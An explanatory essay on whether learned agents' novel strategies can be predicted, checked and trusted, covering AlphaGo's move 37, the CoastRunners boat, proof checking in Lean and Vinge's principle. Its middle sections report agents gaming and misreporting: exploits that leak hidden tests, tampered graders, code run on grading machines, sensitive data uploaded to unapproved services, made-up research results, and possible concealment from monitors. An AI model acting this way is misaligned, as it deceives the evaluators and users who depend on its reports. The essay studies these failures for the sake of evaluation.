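# Whether a learned agent's novel strategies can be predicted, checked and trusted before deployment

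## What a learned agent is and what makes its strategy or input novel

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. Examples include a chess program, a robot that clears a table, and software that books a trip by clicking through websites. Engineers can write an agent's rules by hand, but a learned agent acquires its rules in training, and its makers may not find out how it does a task until they watch it work. Some of the methods that agents have found this way were valuable discoveries, while others defeated the purpose of the task. An unforeseen method may also be dangerous once an agent can act in the world. For these reasons, people want to know how much they can establish about an agent's methods before its release.

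The training in question is trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, and the training program sends back a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks an action, from what it observes and remembers, is its policy. Textbooks write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π picks action a in situation s, so a policy may be partly random. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, not just the next payment:

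G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the mechanism. The program keeps a table with one number for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the rest at 0.5. The program then plays thousands of games. Mostly it moves to the position with the highest number, and now and then it moves at random, since otherwise it would never learn what the neglected moves lead to. After each ordinary move it shifts the estimate for the earlier position s a little towards the estimate for the later position s′:

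V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

With α at 0.1, the rating of a position that leads straight to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In later games the rating of the position before it rises too, so credit for the win spreads back to earlier positions. Against a careless opponent, the program learns to set traps several moves deep, though nobody programmed it to set traps.

In large problems, a neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, replaces the table, so nobody can read the strategy from the entries. The language models behind current software agents first learn from vast amounts of text, and their developers then also train them by reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics and coding (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

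The trainer specifies what earns a score and leaves open how to earn it. In noughts and crosses, the only instruction is that a win counts 1 and anything else counts 0. Trainers don't specify how to win, partly because they often don't know the best way and partly because building advice into the reward can backfire. A chess program rewarded for every piece it captures may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The search keeps whatever strategies score well, including ones that nobody wrote down or thought of.

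### Two cases from 2016

DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Its engineers first trained a network on 30 million moves from human experts' games until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, according to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*. Then they had the program play against versions of itself and reinforced the play that won. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles.

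On 10 March, AlphaGo made the 37th move of the second game. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally against an opposing one. Go players learn early to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some players thought the human operator had misplaced the stone. A match commentator double-checked his screens, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

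Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the program's own calculations gave a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) distinguishes this estimate of human habits, drawn from the record of human games, from the move itself, which came out of self-play. The figure did not measure the move's quality or the chance that AlphaGo would play it, though people often misread it. According to an expert commentary quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo's analysis had pointed to a different continuation, and the program found move 37 only after Lee had played move 36. Inspecting its plans a few moves earlier would therefore not have revealed the move.

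AlphaGo won the game. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it. One win is weak evidence that a single move was good, and Hassabis is not a neutral source. Professionals later adopted the idea, which is better evidence, and Silver describes it as now part of Go knowledge. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. The game it lost was decided by Lee's move 78, which had the same one in ten thousand chance, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Hassabis's log of the match, records that AlphaGo followed it with a mistake.

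The other case is the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats round a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing fast and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

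The learning had worked correctly, since circling was better than racing under the score that OpenAI used. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to make a task easier to learn, and explains that such rewards can change which policy is best. They don't change it if the trainer assigns a number to every situation and makes the extra reward at each step equal to the change in that number. Setting aside the discount γ, a boat that goes round in a loop then gains no extra reward overall, because it loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out. Targets that reappear and give points again lack this property, so the boat can keep gaining points by circling.

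OpenAI's post suggests training on human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players would try to finish the course. That would probably have stopped the agent from circling in the lagoon. But with the same remedy, AlphaGo would have played its brilliant move 37 about once in ten thousand tries. Both agents found their strategies because they were free to depart from human play.

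Both stories are a decade old, and neither was the first of its kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected similar accounts from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, including solutions the researchers had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues add 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them based on new accounts from the scientists involved. They chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such surprises keep happening, but not how often.

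### Input, strategy and output

The word "novelty" covers at least three things. A novel input is a situation unlike those the agent met in training or testing. A novel strategy is a way of reaching the goal that the people responsible for the agent did not foresee. A novel output is an action, or a sequence of actions or words, that the agent has not produced before.

A hypothetical warehouse robot fetches boxes. For each job, it receives a floor plan with the box marked on it and outputs a string of forward, left and right moves. Its makers expect it to use the main aisle.

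One night the robot receives the plan of a building with curved shelving, unlike anything in its training. It still takes the main aisle, using a string of moves it has sent hundreds of times, so only the input is new. The next day it receives a plan it knows well from training and sends another string that it has often used on other plans. On this plan, those moves lead through the staff canteen, a shortcut its makers had never considered. The strategy is new, although the input and the output are both old. On the third day the plan is familiar and the robot keeps to the main aisle, but its policy is slightly random and it sidesteps by one tile at a spot where it never has before. That exact string appears nowhere in the logs, but the difference is unimportant.

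An engineer who compares each string with the logs will flag the harmless sidestep and miss the canteen. A filter for strange floor plans will catch the curved shelves, but it will miss the canteen too.

In Google Arts & Culture's account, Hassabis says that anyone can produce an original Go move by playing at random, but a move is creative only if it also works. Move 37 was a novel strategy, but the output itself was ordinary, because players had put stones on that point in many earlier games. The boat's steering commands were also ordinary, and it circled on the same course it had trained on.

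An input is novel under the definition only if it is *unlike* the situations the agent met earlier. By that standard, the position AlphaGo faced at move 37 was fairly normal for a program that had played itself so many times. Lacking an exact match among earlier positions is not enough, because that is true of almost any position in the middle of a game. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board configurations, and AlphaGo's human training data contained 30 million moves. If every such position counted as novel, the term would be useless. No single threshold for how unlike a situation must be works for every agent.

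### New to whom

The definition of a novel strategy has to mention people, because a program can discover for itself a strategy that people already know. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned without any human games. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver recounts that over 40 days of self-play it worked out the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that no human knew, which professionals now study. The fifth-line shoulder hit that bewildered commentators in 2016 has also become familiar, and anyone who plays it today may be repeating a known move, or "quoting", as *Language Has Two Parameters* puts it.

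Before an agent is released, whether a strategy is novel depends on what the people responsible for the agent expect, so no one can settle the question by examining the agent alone. Two teams could have copies of the same policy, and a strategy could be novel to one team but expected by the other, which had thought harder. A team can also make a strategy less novel without changing the agent, by learning more about it.

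Foreseeing a strategy, in the useful sense, means considering it as a way the agent might really reach its goal, early enough to judge whether that way would be acceptable. Listing every possible move does not meet this standard. Before move 37, there were 36 stones on the board and roughly 325 of the 361 points were still free. DeepMind's engineers could have listed all the free points, including the one played, so they could foresee the move in the weak sense that anyone can foresee a lottery result by listing every possible outcome.

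### Three questions

Whether people can predict, check and trust an agent's novel strategies before release is three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

No one could say in advance that AlphaGo would play move 37. DeepMind could have run the program on that position beforehand, but only if someone had known that the game would reach it, and that depended on Lee's moves.

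We can sometimes check that whatever an agent does will be acceptable, even when we can't predict what it will do. In Go this was easy, because the rules settle which moves are legal and the worst a legal move could do was lose a game. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in a stated set, aims at the same kind of assurance without requiring anyone to predict the system's actions. The boat in CoastRunners was predictable but not acceptable. After watching a few laps of the lagoon, anyone could have predicted the next one, but the laps were useless as racing. The check also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing games, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent raced better than the human players.

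The evidence needed to justify relying on a learned agent depends on the consequences of failure. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul, DeepMind knew that it had beaten Fan Hui by five games to nil. That was a fair reason to expect strong play, but it gave no way to predict how the program would respond to Lee's move 78. It was enough evidence for an exhibition match, where failure meant a lost game and some embarrassment. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and five good runs in a row would be a poor reason to trust an agent with a reactor.

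## How to tell a useful discovery from cheating

An agent cheats when it scores well in a way that the task's rules or purpose exclude. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and an agent can do it without knowing that it is doing anything wrong. The boat that circled in the lagoon was cheating, even though it had learned nothing about racing, because OpenAI wanted it to race. Move 37 was a discovery because the rules allowed it and it helped to win the game, which was the purpose.

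The definition includes both rules and purpose because people rarely write down everything they want. Rules are easier to apply because they don't require guessing what someone wanted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". Most of METR's wording concerns rules, but "expected" also covers what the testers intended, whether or not they wrote it down.

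### Hard cases

The warehouse robot that cut through the staff canteen broke no rule, because its makers had never thought of the canteen. They will probably be pleased with the faster deliveries if it goes through at night, when the room is empty, but they will object if it pushes dusty boxes past people's plates at lunchtime. The robot makes the same moves in both cases, so nobody could tell from the moves alone whether the shortcut is a useful discovery or cheating.

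People classify strategies mainly to decide whether to take a score at face value. A delivery time that depends on spoiling lunch is misleading whoever is to blame. If no rule forbade this, it may be fair to blame the rule-writer and not the agent, which kept to the rules it was given.

OpenAI has used a test based on what users would expect and accept. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the company looked at coding tasks from its own employees and counted those in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol did something "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". It found such actions in about one task in 400, including uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to the model treating whatever the user had not forbidden as allowed. The test needs both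 conditions because users may welcome an action they didn't anticipate.

An agent that exploits a simulator bug is harder to classify, because the same result can be cheating or a useful discovery depending on what the engineers wanted. Suppose they train an agent to design aircraft wings in a simulator that miscalculates the airflow around very thin edges, and the agent produces a very thin wing with huge simulated lift. They wanted a wing that flies, so the score is useless and the agent has cheated. But the engineers have also learned that their simulator is wrong about thin edges, which could be more useful to them than another wing. If they had asked the agent to find faults in the simulator, the same design would have been a complete success.

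It may also be unclear at first whether there is a bug. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that proposed quantum optics experiments, which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. A strange result from a simulator may be an error or a fact about the world that nobody had noticed, and trying it outside the simulator is the way to find out. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, but they say these categories overlap. The thin wing could belong to either, depending on whether the fault is in the lift score or the simulated airflow.

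Looking up an answer can be useful or cheating, depending on why the question was asked. If a customer wants to know the boiling point of acetone, looking it up is the best thing an agent can do. But if an examiner asks the same question to find out what the agent can work out for itself, a looked-up answer doesn't show this, even though it is correct. Because a test is meant to measure the agent, it rules out some methods that a customer would accept.

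Whether a strategy is a discovery or cheating depends on how it relates to the task's purpose, which the rules only partly record. This makes cheating harder to detect automatically, because a program that monitors an agent's actions needs a description of the purpose as well as the rules. In practice, researchers list common types of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, has six categories. These include leakage, where the agent takes the answer from information alongside the task, and tampering, where it edits the scoring program. Other categories cover forged completion markers for required steps and solutions that work only on the checks the agent can see.

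Agents that recognise a shortcut as invalid may take it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Its judges found cheating in 57.1 percent of runs, often through exploits that the agent had recognised as invalid. Prompting the agents to consider validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, so misunderstanding cannot be the main cause. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's one in 400 is a general rate of cheating. The *BAITBENCH* figure is much higher partly because its tasks were synthetic and each contained a planted shortcut.

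### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR had set out to measure the model's time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

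To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It runs the agent six times on each task and then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, an agent would succeed on 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

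A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for that long, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. In a note published by METR (2026) in January, one of the measure's main authors adds that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean all tasks shorter than X can be delegated, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

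By METR's count, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

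None of these treatments measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task properly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run can overestimate the model, because an agent may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks. Even before this test, METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

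Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how much cheating METR catches, because any cheating it misses counts as success. METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, and people also look for suspicious runs. Several reviewers then check the runs this turns up. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

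METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents itself, so METR reasoned that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Either successful training against cheating or better concealment could produce that result. METR says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

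### Proofs that a computer can check

METR's difficulty came from having to judge how the model had reached its answers. For some tasks, people can check an answer without knowing where it came from. For example, anyone can check the claim that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97 by multiplying the two numbers. Results vary greatly in how fully they can be checked this way, and mathematical proofs are among the most checkable.

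Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, can write mathematical statements and proofs. Each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The author's reputation and the elegance of the argument don't affect the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described one AI-written proof from his project as the most horrendous he had ever read, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 22 August 2026, he and his collaborator Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, that Lean accepted.

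On 8 September OpenAI announced a much larger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids with friction flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean checks every step of a proof, as Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* explains, so nobody has to trust the agents' logic.

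Lean checks that the proof proves the formal statement in the file, but only a person can confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Small details can change the meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so (a − b) + b does not always equal a. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is worse, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction and Lean will accept the proof.

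The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labelled A to D. A and B say that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D say that it can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. Their proof applies a smooth outside force to a fluid that starts at rest, so anyone who reads only that "fluids can blow up" may wrongly think the theorem is about a fluid with no outside force. For the Euler equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the problem with an outside force, and OpenAI's agents solved it without one, which is a separate result.

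The method is useful because reading the statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading the proof. According to a discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, a sceptical reader can look for a changed theorem statement and for extra axioms that the proof assumes. The checker could also have bugs. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader reported hearing from better-informed people that such bugs seem to show up only in examples built to exploit them, and that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely fault. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find a bug to exploit. This worry is reasonable, since an agent rewarded for passing the checker has a reason to look for such bugs.

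### Judges that look at the screen

Most office work has no equivalent of a proof checker. A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and somebody has to decide whether it did what the user asked. Engineers can write a separate program to check the files and settings for each task, but these programs are slow to write and break easily. A common alternative is to have another AI model judge the agent's screenshots, but a screenshot may not show whether the agent saved the file.

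*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that can gather its own evidence of whether an agent succeeded. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the last few screenshots, and lists the conditions for success. If it can't determine whether every condition was met, it sends a second model, the probe, into the live system to look for the missing evidence. One task was to turn off a setting called Presenter Console, which didn't appear in any screenshot. The trained judge specified which menu to open, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Without that direction, the probe took nine steps and never found it. The judge is also instructed not to accept a label such as "Done" in the agent's action history as evidence.

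To test the judge, Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of task-specific checking programs on 414 attempts at desktop tasks. The judge agreed with the programs 74 percent of the time without probing and 82 percent with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round. Much larger models without this training did worse on average across desktop, phone and web tasks. On the web tasks, even the trained judge scored only 63 percent.

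These figures are probably somewhat generous, because Wang and colleagues kept only attempts that came out the same way in six replays, which removes the erratic cases. When they used the judge to train an agent, the judge disagreed with the checking programs on 18.6 percent of verdicts. Its false-negative rate, for attempts it wrongly failed, was only 4.6 percent, and another 0.4 percent of verdicts were unresolved. Most of the errors must therefore have been passes for failed attempts, and errors of that kind reward cheating. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries still rose from 44 to 47 percent during training, so a flawed judge can be useful for training.

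### Results that come late or never

An agent can also exploit the delay between when its work is checked and when the flaws appear. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, gives as one example of cheating an agent that intentionally substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable fix, so the system runs when checked but breaks down later. The researchers could spot the substitution because they knew what a durable fix would be, but an ordinary customer might find out only when the system failed again.

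Some plans are hard to judge even after years of waiting. Suppose an agent advises a town on how high to build a wall to withstand a once-in-a-century flood. Thirty years without a flood would give the town almost no evidence about the advice, and if a flood came and the wall held, the town still wouldn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. The council would have to judge the plan by its reasoning, either trusting the agent's account or redoing the work.

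Current models are also weaker on tasks of this sort. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check solutions, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The lack of quick, reliable checks makes it hard both to train an agent to do such work well and to trust the results.

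### What an exact check leaves out

There is a good argument that exact checking makes novel strategies harmless. A checker is sound if every result it accepts is correct, even when the result comes from an agent that nobody understands, using methods that nobody foresaw. A user with a sound checker can therefore let the agent search freely, without predicting its behavior or watching it, and the worst outcome is a rejected answer and some wasted computing. People can examine the checker before they release the agent, then use it to check each new result.

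Soundness matters more as the search gets larger. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad answers, independently each time, and an agent submits 50 bad answers. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If the checker's error rate is zero, the chance of it accepting a wrong answer stays at zero however many answers the agent submits. It is therefore sensible to have 10,000 agents work on a theorem when Lean checks the proof. With a judge that is right 82 percent of the time, the same approach would mostly find the judge's mistakes. A trained agent can do worse than this calculation suggests, because it learns which mistakes are rewarded and so its attempts are not independent.

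The argument covers only whether the result is correct, and a correct result can still do harm. For example, the factors of a large number are easy to check, but some large numbers protect other people's encrypted messages, and their factors would pass the same check.

Checking the result also doesn't show how the agent obtained it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting drafts of their work into OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them or had access to them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Lean can't settle this dispute, because the theorem is true either way and the proof file doesn't record what the model had trained on or had access to.

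The check also misses side effects. An agent that must produce a correct sales report might delete a colleague's files to make room for it, and the report would still be correct. The agent can also attack the checking program through the result it submits. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating in agent tests, found checking programs that opened the agent's submission in a way that let code hidden inside it run during the evaluation. In an early version of an *Incident-Arena* task, an agent became able to run its own code on the grading machine.

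Checking the agent therefore requires evidence from the whole run. In *BenchShield*, 314 of 456 recorded runs contained cheating, which typically began in the middle, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Inspecting the starting conditions or checking the final answer would not have caught it. An inspection beforehand can find weaknesses that an agent might use, but evaluators need detailed records of the run to tell whether the agent used one to affect its score.

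## Predicting results without predicting actions

A record of a run exists only after the agent has acted, so anyone who wants to know beforehand what it will do has to predict it. According to an argument named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, nobody can fully predict an agent more capable than they are. Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know what the character would do next.

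Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article from an online reference work, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has three steps:

1. Whoever could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player, by making the predicted moves.
2. We cannot play as well as that player.
3. So we cannot predict every move.

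Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses the same reasoning to prove that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The proof still allows people to predict some decisions. For example, anyone can guess that a strong chess player will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance.

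As a chess program gets stronger, a human opponent becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict the individual turns but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

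### Ratings and moves in chess

Chess players have ratings, and the Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. As Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the expected score is not the chance of winning, because strong players often draw. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

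The Elo formula uses only the two players' ratings, with no information about their moves, and it fits real games fairly well. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) analysed 1.54 million games from the World Chess Federation. In the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2 percent, a little less than the formula predicts. With gaps of 700 to 900 points, they scored about 98 to 100 percent.

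Moves are much harder to predict than results. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested Maia-3, a program trained to predict human moves, on games from the website Lichess. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, its first guess was right about 62 or 63 percent of the time. If each guess had an independent 62 percent chance of being right, the chance of predicting all of a player's moves in a 40-move game would be 0.62⁴⁰, or about one in 200 million. The comparison with Elo is a little unfair, since a game has only three possible results and a typical position has twenty or more legal moves. Even so, a forecaster can be almost certain who will win and still be wrong about more than a third of the moves.

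These programs also show that better players are sometimes easier to predict. Another program of this kind, described in *Otter* (2026), correctly guessed 49.5 percent of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4 percent of moves by players rated in the 1900s. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Maia-3, suggests that weak players are so inconsistent that even a perfect model of them would often guess wrong, while strong players are steadier but have reasons that are harder to model. In Carlson's tests, accuracy for players rated above 3000 rose from 61 to 68 percent, mostly because he added calculations from Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. That is consistent with Vinge's principle, which concerns predictors weaker than the player.

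Being better at chess than someone isn't enough to predict their moves. In *Maia-2* (2024), the chess engine Stockfish chose the same move as the human player only 36 to 45 percent of the time, because it searches for the best move and people often play something else.

### Why the moves don't add up to the result

Predicting a total more easily than its parts is not remarkable in itself. One reader of a rerun of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but many tosses will come up heads about half the time, and the coin isn't intelligent. Another reader made the same point about a pinball, which ends up in the hole at the bottom however it bounces.

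The chances at each step are enough to work out the overall result for a coin or a pinball, but a thought experiment from Arbital shows that they are not enough for a player like Deep Blue. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue could make in each position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but you expect RandomBlue to do far worse. You would also interpret a surprising move differently. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

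Your confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing that it picks moves by calculating which ones lead to a win, and can't come from your guesses about its moves.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested Allie, a program that comes close to being a real RandomBlue. Allie learned from human games and matched 55.7 percent of human moves. When it drew its moves at random from its own predictions, it was about level with weaker players but scored only 11.1 percent against players rated above 2400. The Elo formula gives that score for a player about 360 points weaker than the opponent. When Allie could look ahead and compare the consequences of its moves, it played about evenly with players rated around 2500. Predicting most of a strong player's moves is evidently not enough to play like one, because the remaining moves can decide the game.

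### Where the principle fails

Vinge's principle doesn't hold in noughts and crosses, because a person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly and no program can play better. We may still be unable to predict a perfect program's exact move, since all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play. But we can list every sound move it might make and what would follow from each.

The principle requires what Arbital calls a *rich domain*, which has two features. First, it has too many possible strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for people to search them all for the best ones. Second, its known workings don't make it easy to prove that a given event cannot happen. Chess has only the first feature, because its rules determine what can happen on the board. The same article ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than Go considered purely as a set of rules, because real players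 sit in a room, use physical equipment and can be bribed.

An agent can also be surprising without being capable. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* observed that an opponent who moves at random is surprising but loses. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a less trivial case, in which an agent that searches among possibilities people find hard to handle may do things they did not expect, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Similarly, the boat in CoastRunners needed no great intelligence to circle in a lagoon, but people overlooked this strategy because they were thinking about racing. A team therefore can't assume that it has foreseen an agent's strategies just because it is cleverer than the agent.

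People can sometimes learn to predict strategies that baffled them at first. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four top grandmasters tried chess puzzles that illustrated ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. Before studying AlphaZero's calculations, each player picked its move in 0 to 38 percent of the puzzles. Afterward, each picked its move in 42 to 58 percent of new puzzles on the same ideas. The study was small and had no comparison group, and one player improved by only six percentage points. Still, it suggests that some of the gap between people and a stronger program comes from habits that people can change.

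### Running a copy

The claim that we cannot play as well as Deep Blue is true only when we work without its help. Arbital limits the principle to predictions "without machine aid". A reader commented there that a person could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves.

Engineers can predict a program's move in a given position by running a copy of the program, which nobody can do with Kasparov. If the policy is partly random, they can run the copy many times to estimate how likely each action is, or give the copy and the original the same random numbers so that both choose the same action. This doesn't contradict Vinge's principle, because with the copy's help the engineers could also play as well as Deep Blue.

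This kind of prediction can be exact, but it covers one input at a time. A hypothetical factory controller that reads ten sensors, each with 100 possible values, has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion inputs a second would take more than 3,000 years. An agent with a memory would require testing many more cases, because its action also depends on what it observed earlier.

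The other difficulty is that the agent's next input depends on how the world responds to its last action. A copy of a travel-booking agent will show which button the agent would click on a given page, but not what the airline's website would display next or how a clerk would answer the agent's email. Engineers can run the copy in a simulated world, but what they learn will be only as accurate as the simulation.

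The quickest way to find out what some programs will do may be to run them. Yampolskiy draws on this idea, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, but also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes are predictable if one ignores the small details. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out predicting results.

### Knowing the goal

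The passenger on the way to the airport assumes that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route, and knows the city. If the friend secretly wants to go somewhere else, their driving skill makes the passenger's prediction worse, because a good driver will reliably reach the wrong place. Predictions from the Elo formula similarly depend on both players trying to win. The formula gives a grandmaster rated 800 points above an opponent an expected score of 0.99, but a grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will score 0.

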